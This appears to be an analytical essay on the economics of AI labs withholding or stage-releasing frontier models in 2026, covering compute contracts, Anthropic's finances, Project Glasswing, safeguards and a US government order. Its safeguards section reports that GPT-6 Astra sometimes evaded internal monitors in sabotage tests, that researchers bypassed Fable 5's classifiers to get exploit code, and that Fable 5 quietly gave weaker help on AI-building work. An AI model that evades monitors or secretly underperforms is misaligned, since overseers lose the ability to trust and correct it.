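In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and about $7.7 billion on everything else, including the $2.0 billion donation charge. That left an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. (The company's net loss of $104 billion over nine months says little about its ability to pay. Most of it is an accounting charge that arose because the company became more valuable.)

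If Anthropic's other costs, excluding the donation charge, stayed at $5.7 billion a quarter, it would need about $23 billion in quarterly revenue to cover them and its contracted compute. That is 36% more than it had, so another quarter of 47% growth would be enough. The actual requirement is somewhat higher, because the fees Anthropic pays to sales partners grow with its revenue and any further short-term rentals would add to its costs.

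After reading Anthropic's October prospectus, Timothy Lee concluded in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that the company's annual revenue must eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its commitments. He could not tell whether growth had slowed only briefly or demand for products such as Claude Code was nearing its limit. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

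### What a lab gives up by withholding a model

A large bill does not by itself make it expensive to withhold a model. The lab owes the same amount if it releases the model and if it doesn't, so the bill drops out of the comparison. What remains is the difference in what the machines earn:

**Cost of holding back = what the new model would earn on the compute it uses − what that compute earns in its next best use + the value of the lost lead**

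The last term covers only what the lab loses after it releases the model, such as customers who switched to a rival and stayed. The first two terms already include the sales it misses before then.

Suppose a lab pays $100 million a month for compute and sells all of it through its existing models. At $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, it takes in $200 million a month. A new model would earn $2.50 per dollar, so moving all the machines to it would bring in $250 million. If the lab withholds the new model, it forgoes $50 million a month in revenue and may also lose any lead it has over competitors.

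If the lab doubles its capacity, at a total cost of $200 million a month, but finds no customers for the added half, it could run the new model on the idle machines. It would earn $250 million a month from the new model while still earning $200 million from the old ones. Withholding the new model would then cost the lab $250 million a month, five times as much as before.

The cost of withholding the model depends on how the lab would otherwise use its machines. The lab's compute bill also doubled, but that didn't raise the cost. If the lab had sold the added half at $2 per dollar too, withholding the model would again cost $50 million.

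| Use of the $100 million of compute if the lab withholds the model | Worth per month | Cost of holding back, before lost lead |
|---|---|---|
| Serving more customers with existing models | $200 million | $50 million |
| Returning it under a contract the lab can cancel | $100 million saved | $150 million |
| Renting it out at half of what it cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Standing idle | Nothing | $250 million |

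Take-or-pay terms raise the cost of withholding a model only when the lab has spare capacity. A lab that could return its idle machines would save $100 million, so withholding the model would cost it $150 million. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would have to keep paying for those machines, and withholding would cost $250 million. When machines are scarce, the contract doesn't change the cost, because no lab would return machines that earn twice what they cost.

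Even a small amount of idle capacity changes the result. For every tenth of the new model's machines that would stand idle without it, holding the model back costs another $20 million a month. If a quarter would stand idle, the monthly cost doubles from $50 million to $100 million.

The $250 million is an upper limit for this example, reached only if nobody who buys the new model gives up an old one. If sales of the old models fell by $80 million after the release, withholding the new model would cost $170 million.

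Withholding a model can be expensive even when compute is scarce. If the new model earned $5 per dollar of compute instead of $2.50, a lab with no spare machines would give up $300 million a month by withholding it. A model far better than anything else on the market could plausibly earn that much, and a lab is also most likely to consider such a model too dangerous to sell. The lab may also find a better use for the compute than serving customers, such as running the withheld model for its own research, which a later section examines.

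### Which case Anthropic was in

Anthropic says it has been consistently short of compute, which puts it in the first case. It also expects demand for advanced AI to be limited "principally by the availability of compute", according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Outside evidence supports the claim that demand exceeded computing capacity in early 2026, though a company selling shares has an obvious reason to make that claim. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February alone and would have added more with more compute. The firm asked every specialist cloud provider it knew for a small group of chips and found that other buyers had taken everything. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old.

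Anthropic's spending in the third quarter is better evidence than its description of the market. The company is unlikely to have paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute, at well above the usual price, while suitable machines of its own stood idle. While the lab is renting at such prices, a machine it frees by withholding a model is worth at least the price of the rental it replaces. If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under a long contract, as assumed in the previous section, each dollar of contracted compute freed would save the lab at least $1.50.

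Yet Anthropic also tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. A company with more customers than it can serve would seem to have little need for another model if it could sell every chip-hour anyway.

The cost of holding back a model depends partly on how much compute the model needs for each task. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving its margins, partly through a lower price and partly through better efficiency. If a new model needed 25% less compute for the same work, the lab could do a third more work on the same machines, and withholding the model would mean turning away customers it could have served. A compute shortage therefore makes it more expensive to withhold an efficient model. It reduces the cost mainly for a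 large model whose revenue wouldn't make up for the compute it takes from existing customers.

The shortage also depends on the lab having good models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article cites an estimate by Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The commentator thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to disappointment with several Claude models and to a strong new OpenAI model. If a lab falls behind for long enough, its waiting customers will go elsewhere and the machines it ordered for them will stand idle.

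A lab developing several models on overlapping schedules can withhold one and release another, so its customers still get something new. Withholding one model therefore costs much less than stopping all releases. Anthropic, for example, could restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026 and go on selling newer versions of Opus.

The filing therefore supports the claim that restriction cost Anthropic relatively little in April, but only for one model and for a limited time. More computing capacity is coming. Microsoft's contract began in November 2026, Anthropic expects all of SpaceX's capacity by December, and more chips from Broadcom and the first from AMD should follow in 2027. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. If that happens, Anthropic will move towards the second case, and the same restriction could cost it several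 times as much.

### What weakens the pressure

Anthropic has enough cash to forgo a good deal of revenue. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its initial public offering in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A private share sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC brought another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The total, about $237 billion, is more than three times what Anthropic owes for compute in the year to September 2027.

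If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and other costs at $5.7 billion a quarter, Anthropic would spend about $25 billion more than it took in during the first year, and about $71 billion more each year after that, when the larger compute bills come due. Its cash would run out around the autumn of 2030, or somewhat sooner if it also took up the capacity it has reserved without a fixed price.

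Withholding one model would cost little compared with these reserves. If a new model would have raised revenue by 20%, withholding it for three months would cost about $3.4 billion, or 1.4% of the cash, which Anthropic can afford. It would find it much harder to survive several years of withholding its best models while rivals sold theirs, because its commitments require revenue to keep growing.

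A lab can also rent out machines it doesn't need. SpaceX did this when its AI business moved training to a newer data centre and let Anthropic use the older one, Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX called the deal an opportunity to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

Anthropic would find it harder to offset its costs by subletting capacity. Its contracts with Broadcom, Google and Amazon are much more binding than its largest Nvidia contract, which it will soon be able to cancel at short notice, and they largely cover the chips that are hardest to sublet.

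Shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to release a model. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Amazon has no voting shares and no board seat. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the founders may make decisions against shareholders' financial interests.

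Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to give up revenue for safety, but it sets no standard for when a model is too dangerous to sell. The founders have their own reasons to want growth, including the value of their shares and their belief that Anthropic should be among the leading labs.

On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The new money makes that promise more believable for any single release. But founder control protects the company only from its shareholders, so suppliers can still demand payment and lenders can still declare a default. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in stages, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. If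 Anthropic slowed its expansion to match a slower release schedule, it could lose some of that money.

### Renting from rivals

The SpaceX deal began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion. The price will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, according to the prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic's entire compute bill was about $3.3 billion a month.

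Anthropic could use the 90-day exit to stop renting from SpaceX and avoid paying for idle machines while it holds back a model. In the example above, such a clause reduces the monthly cost of holding back from $250 million to $150 million after the notice period.

But SpaceX has the same right, and would be most likely to use it when compute is scarce. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Once the initial periods end, Anthropic could lose the machines as early as the second quarter of 2027, and would have three months to replace capacity that normally takes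 12 to 18 months to arrive. Claude's subscribers would probably notice the loss first, because the original deal mainly provided compute for serving them.

Anthropic's payments also support a competitor. Once all the capacity is delivered, they will come to about $37 billion a year, which SpaceX can spend on training Grok. If Anthropic holds a model back, SpaceX still receives the payments and faces weaker competition until the model comes out.

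Google cannot withdraw as easily as SpaceX, and Anthropic owes it at least $114.5 billion through 2033. Google also resells Claude, and at the offer price its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion. When Anthropic withholds a model, Google loses some sales and perhaps some of the value of its stake. But it can offer its own Gemini models to the same cloud customers, and Anthropic still owes it the minimum payment.

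In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warns that these companies could favour their own models in price or placement. A customer who already buys Claude through Google's cloud can try Gemini without finding a new supplier, so Anthropic could lose that customer more easily during a long restriction.

Anthropic has begun to reduce this dependence through a plan it calls Anthropic Direct (UA.News, *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, 2026). Outside partners provide the land, power and daily operation of data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. Partners that don't train competing models have less reason to take the machines back. But some of Anthropic's agreements last as long as twenty years, and the more of its compute it holds under such long agreements, the less it can give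 up if it decides to sell fewer models.

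## How staged access works and how much compute it needs

A lab with long contracts to pay for can use staged access to restrict a model without taking it off the market altogether. The early stages need little compute because few people use the model. Later stages need far more to serve the new customers and monitor how they use it.

### Why defenders go first

A model that can find security flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and those who want to break into it. Attackers can act faster because they need only one flaw that works, while maintainers have to confirm each flaw, write a patch, test it and get users to install it. If both groups get the model on the same day, attackers can exploit flaws that maintainers have only just heard about. Giving maintainers the model months earlier lets them fix many of those flaws first. OpenAI cites the same reason for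 giving such models to defenders.

Defenders lose their head start if attackers get the model too, so a lab has to keep out everyone it hasn't approved. This is hard to do perfectly, and some people gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Before the launch, Anthropic had also accidentally leaked a draft announcement through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. A lab can cut off an intruder using the model on its servers, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

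Early access also achieves little if defenders find flaws but don't fix them. They have limited time to do so, because a rival may release an equally capable model without safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It feared that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two recent graduates of Brown University had already published a model of the same size in August, about six months after OpenAI first withheld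 the full version. They trained it using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so a wider release used none of OpenAI's computing capacity. Labs now run their best models in data centres they own or rent, and every group they give access to adds to the load on those data centres.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists its launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered all these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits in total. Once the credits ran out, they would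 pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

The $100 million in credits averages $2 million for each of about 50 organisations, the same amount that 8,300 people would pay in a year for a $20 monthly subscription. Glasswing therefore had few customers, but each could use the model heavily. Serving them would still take only a small share of what Anthropic spends on serving customers. If Anthropic earned $6.80 per dollar of serving cost on Mythos Preview, its company-wide average in the first half of 2026, $100 million of use would cost about $15 million to provide. That is 0.6% of the $2.38 billion it spent on serving customers in those six months. Even if the list price just covered the cost, the share would be about 4%.

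Everyone else could still buy Claude Opus, the next most capable model. Anthropic also planned to introduce its new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, so that it could find their flaws using a less dangerous model.

The model quickly found flaws that people had missed for years. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

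Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, but outsiders checked part of the work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

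Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. If they made all those fixes after the April announcement, they were fixing about 50 a month. Anthropic expected its existing scans to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which would take six and a half years to repair at that rate. Maintainers would have to work 6.5 to 13 times as fast to finish in the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected to pass before rivals had such models.

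The pace was likely to rise. Anthropic had sent many of its reports recently, the industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, so spending more compute on scanning would only have lengthened their queue.

Compute can help with repairs as well. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, though that count may include minor ones. They had an advantage because they were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Many companies using a smaller model may therefore repair more software than a few using a stronger one, at least where the smaller model can find the flaws.

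In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 of them each used $200,000 worth of Mythos Preview, a tenth of the average Glasswing allowance, the total would be $40 billion at list price. At the margin assumed above, providing this would cost Anthropic nearly $6 billion, about two and a half times what it spent on serving all its customers in the first half of 2026. A lab therefore needs very little compute to equip the largest software companies, but would need far more to equip most defenders, unless the model became cheaper to run.

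### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic says the two differ mainly in their classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or possible distillation (using one model's answers to train another), Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover to Opus 4.8.

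Anthropic can also remove one set of safeguards and leave the others in place. It planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but still block hacking.

This arrangement restricts a model's dangerous uses but leaves most of the demand for it. Anthropic could sell the new model to everyone, but it needed enough machines to run it. Fable 5 was priced at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, 60% less than Mythos Preview but twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. If a job takes as many tokens on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, customers who pay by the token have a reason to save the larger model for work that needs it.

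Price doesn't ration subscribers' use in the same way, because an extra request costs them nothing until they reach a limit. Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use the model until Anthropic had enough capacity to make it a standard part of their plans. Anthropic set no such time limit for customers who paid by the token.

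Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September at the same base price, while Mythos 5.1 remained available only to vetted partners. Anthropic also cut the price of reusing information the model had already processed by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Reuse needs less compute than processing the same material again, so the discount encourages customers to use less compute. In October Anthropic replaced the division between partners and everyone else with three levels of access, and security professionals can now apply for the level that suits their work.

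### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company's rules required stronger safeguards before release, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

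The general version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Approved customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, can use a version that helps with common defensive work but won't develop exploits, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to serve defenders, because it regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

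Daybreak organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the limited start would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". The permanent limits on hacking save much less compute than the limited start, since they affect only a small part of what customers want from the model. The delay annoyed users, and Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

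Astra's prices started at $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5's. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. If that holds in ordinary use, each machine can serve more customers, but the lower cost per task may also increase demand.

Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Restricting access at first lets Google measure how heavily the first customers use the model before it commits more machines. Google makes its own chips, but it still needs that information because its computing capacity also has to serve its other products and cloud customers such as Anthropic.

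### What the safeguards cost

Classifiers and monitors use compute of their own. OpenAI runs a monitor on all of Astra's work for outside customers that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web, to catch misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. If a monitor used a tenth as much compute as the model it watched, a lab with no spare machines would serve about 9% fewer requests. Monitors can also miss misbehavior. In tests where researchers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

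A lab can use less compute to check requests by doing it in two steps. In Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and only the requests it flags get a further check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Reading that activity should take little compute, because the model has to produce it anyway. If the further check takes a tenth as much compute as an answer, running it on 100 requests would use as much compute as ten answers. If the probe flags only ten of those requests, the further checks would use as much as one answer.

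Sending flagged requests to a smaller model may save some compute. If five of every 100 requests go to a model that needs half as much compute per answer, the lab saves the equivalent of 2.5 of the larger model's answers, minus any compute the larger model had already used on those requests.

Refusing legitimate requests probably hurts a lab more. Almost everyone who asks a model about software is harmless, so even an accurate classifier will mostly stop harmless people. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will block about 200 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. Anthropic deliberately made its classifiers for Fable 5 overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. On a help page, it tells security professionals to expect frequent handovers to Opus and does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology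 research. Some of those customers can apply for a less restricted version, while others have reason to try a rival's model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a similar warning about Astra's safeguards.

Anthropic had disclosed, deep in a technical document, that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building frontier language models without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic apologised and said that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over such requests instead. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction entirely. Unlike the limits on hacking, this restriction directly affected people doing the same work as Anthropic, and hiding it would have made it hard for them to tell whether the model was weak or restricted.

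Anthropic also began keeping all requests and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. The rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept no data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A bank or hospital that had bought Claude on those terms had to accept the new rule or use a weaker model. Customers pushed back, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic introduced a system meant to restore their earlier level of privacy while letting it police misuse, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. For the three months before that, the safeguard had reduced demand for the model among customers with confidential data.

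Safeguards also take skilled people away from other work. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

### The Commerce Department's order

Three days after that launch, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, so it shut them off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

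The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models. But this is Anthropic's own account of a dispute about its product, and the government didn't explain its concern in detail in its letter.

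Anthropic complied but objected that no lab could make a model fully resist such tricks, and that the same standard would stop nearly all of the industry's new releases. It had a point about the standard, because a classifier that blocks 99.9% of attempts still fails once in a thousand, and a generally released model faces many thousands of attempts. The government could reply that a lab should not sell a model to everyone if its safety depends on safeguards that are known to fail. The disagreement is about how much harm a successful bypass allows, which is why Anthropic proposed scoring bypasses by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work, and how easily attackers can find and use them.

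On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which many customers buy Claude for.

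Anthropic could keep selling its other models throughout, so the order did not leave all of Fable 5's machines idle. The interruption upset its plan for rationing capacity, because subscribers got only about three days of the promised two weeks of access. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July, and then had to buy credits to use it.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders that staged access was meant to help. Foreign organisations had more to lose, because Anthropic had just begun extending Glasswing to more countries. On 30 June, when Fable 5 was about to return to customers worldwide, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

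## Was Mythos Preview held back for danger or for lack of compute?

Anthropic's official reason for restricting Mythos Preview was danger. In the abstract of the model's system card, the technical document published with a new model, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". Some observers thought Anthropic instead lacked the computing capacity to serve it. If they were right, we can learn little from the restriction about what the company would do with a dangerous model if it had capacity to spare.

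### The rival explanations

The compute explanation appeared the day Mythos Preview launched, when the investor Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession* that the restriction was mainly about hardware and that Anthropic could not afford to run its own model. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, gave a fuller version the following week in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*.

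Thompson argued that companies keep their AI chips running, so using them to serve a model means giving up whatever else they could have done. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, had recently grown less than investors expected because Microsoft kept new chips for its own products and researchers. Anthropic was already too short of compute to serve its existing models well. Opening Mythos to subscribers, who don't pay for each request, would have made the shortage much worse. In its April memo, OpenAI also pointed investors to lack of compute as the explanation for Mythos's restricted release.

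Thompson didn't think compute was the only reason Anthropic held Mythos back. He supported giving it to defenders, because a later model would be a serious threat even if this one wasn't. But he also saw a commercial benefit in keeping the model away from rivals who might copy it. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Good copies that anyone can download would limit what Anthropic could charge, and the companies running them would compete with Anthropic for chips.

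Finally, Thompson accused Anthropic of using danger as advertising, an approach he called "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool".

Each explanation leads us to expect something different about who would get the model first and what would end the restriction.

| Possible reason | Who should get access first | What should end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | People who defend important software | Safeguards that block misuse, or repaired software |
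| Lack of compute | Customers who pay the most per chip-hour | More machines, or a model that is cheaper to run |
| Copying | Known organisations unlikely to train a rival on the answers | Reliable ways to detect copying |
| Publicity | Famous companies | Sales becoming worth more than the attention |

### Signs of a shortage

The best evidence of a shortage is Anthropic's own draft launch post, which leaked in March. In it, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft also warned that hackers could misuse the model and set out a plan to give defenders a head start. Anthropic therefore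 had both reasons in mind at least twelve days before the launch. It is unlikely that Anthropic was using danger to hide a shortage, because it mentioned the expense in a draft written for possible publication.

Demand had also grown faster than Anthropic planned for. In a June interview with Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company had planned for compute to grow tenfold a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. Steady tenfold annual growth would be about 1.8-fold per quarter, so by the end of that quarter Anthropic had roughly 70% more business than such a plan would have covered.

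Customers noticed the strain. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April. That meant roughly 20 hours of disruption, which is substandard for business software. Anthropic's status page (2026) showed 98.82% availability for the claude.ai website over the 90 days to 10 June, or about 25 hours of disruption. Anthropic also limited use at peak hours, according to Fortune (2026).

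Some failures had causes other than a lack of chips. In the forum thread *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (timpera, 2026), an Anthropic engineer attributed an outage on 26 and 27 March to a network fault in the company's cloud infrastructure. Fortune reported in April that Anthropic blamed a decline in Claude Code's performance on three engineering mistakes. The uptime figures therefore probably overstate the shortage, although the peak-hour limits are hard to explain without one.

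Mythos Preview was also expensive. RDCO's *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), a summary of an earlier Thompson newsletter, puts the model's price per token at five times that of Opus 4.6. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Claude Mythos #3* thought this price might be close to the true cost of running such a large model on the chips then available in quantity. The reader estimated that newer chips might reduce the cost to twice that of Opus by the end of 2026.

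If the price did reflect the cost, Mythos Preview earned about as much per chip-hour as Opus. A compute shortage would then be a reason to charge a high price, but not to turn away customers willing to pay it. Anthropic could have left subscribers out and sold the model to any company that paid by the token. Thompson's argument therefore explains why subscribers didn't get Mythos Preview, but not why a company offering the full price couldn't buy it.

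A shortage of chips would have given Anthropic no reason to select customers by whether they defended important software. Suitable chips may have been so scarce that even this price would have attracted too many customers, and Anthropic was struggling to keep Claude running, so it had reason to avoid an unpredictable new load. But it could have controlled that load with a waiting list or a limit on each customer's use.

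### What outside tests found

If Mythos Preview was dangerous, outside testers should have been able to confirm it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the model's hacking skills in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports AISI's results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

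These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack links many steps, so AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

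AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost $2,500 to $12,500 at list price, depending on the mix of input and output. If every attempt used its full allowance, each successful takeover cost about $8,000 to $42,000. A criminal gang could afford that, so a high price would have limited demand for Anthropic's chips without keeping the model from attackers.

The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against strong defences. Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. On AISI's easier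 "Apprentice" exercises, its score was broadly similar to those of other recent models, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*.

In February, AISI estimated that AI hacking capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" that trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. This supports Anthropic's warning that more such models were coming, and it limits how much the public could gain from Anthropic restricting its own model.

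Outside reviewers had also confirmed that about nine in ten of the open-source flaws they checked were real. This and AISI's results make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger. But Anthropic could have had a sound safety reason to hold the model back and still have done so mainly for commercial reasons.

### Who got access

Thompson described the companies with access as having a high capacity and willingness to pay. Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase have the money, but they also run software that millions of people depend on, so Anthropic might have chosen them for either reason. The Linux Foundation and open-source maintainers are a better test of Anthropic's motive, because they are important to security but unlikely to be among the highest bidders. Anthropic also gave its partners free credits, which is odd for a lab trying to earn as much as possible from each chip.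 Amazon's cloud division gave priority to defensive cybersecurity when it offered the model, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

The partner list fits the danger explanation best, but it shows only why Anthropic let these organisations in, not why it excluded everyone else. Serving about 50 organisations took little compute, so Anthropic could have chosen them for their value to security even if it lacked the compute to serve others.

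In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, an administration official confirmed to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use of the model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays the *Journal*'s report. Even if the report is right, it describes officials' beliefs about Anthropic's capacity, and they may have known little about it.

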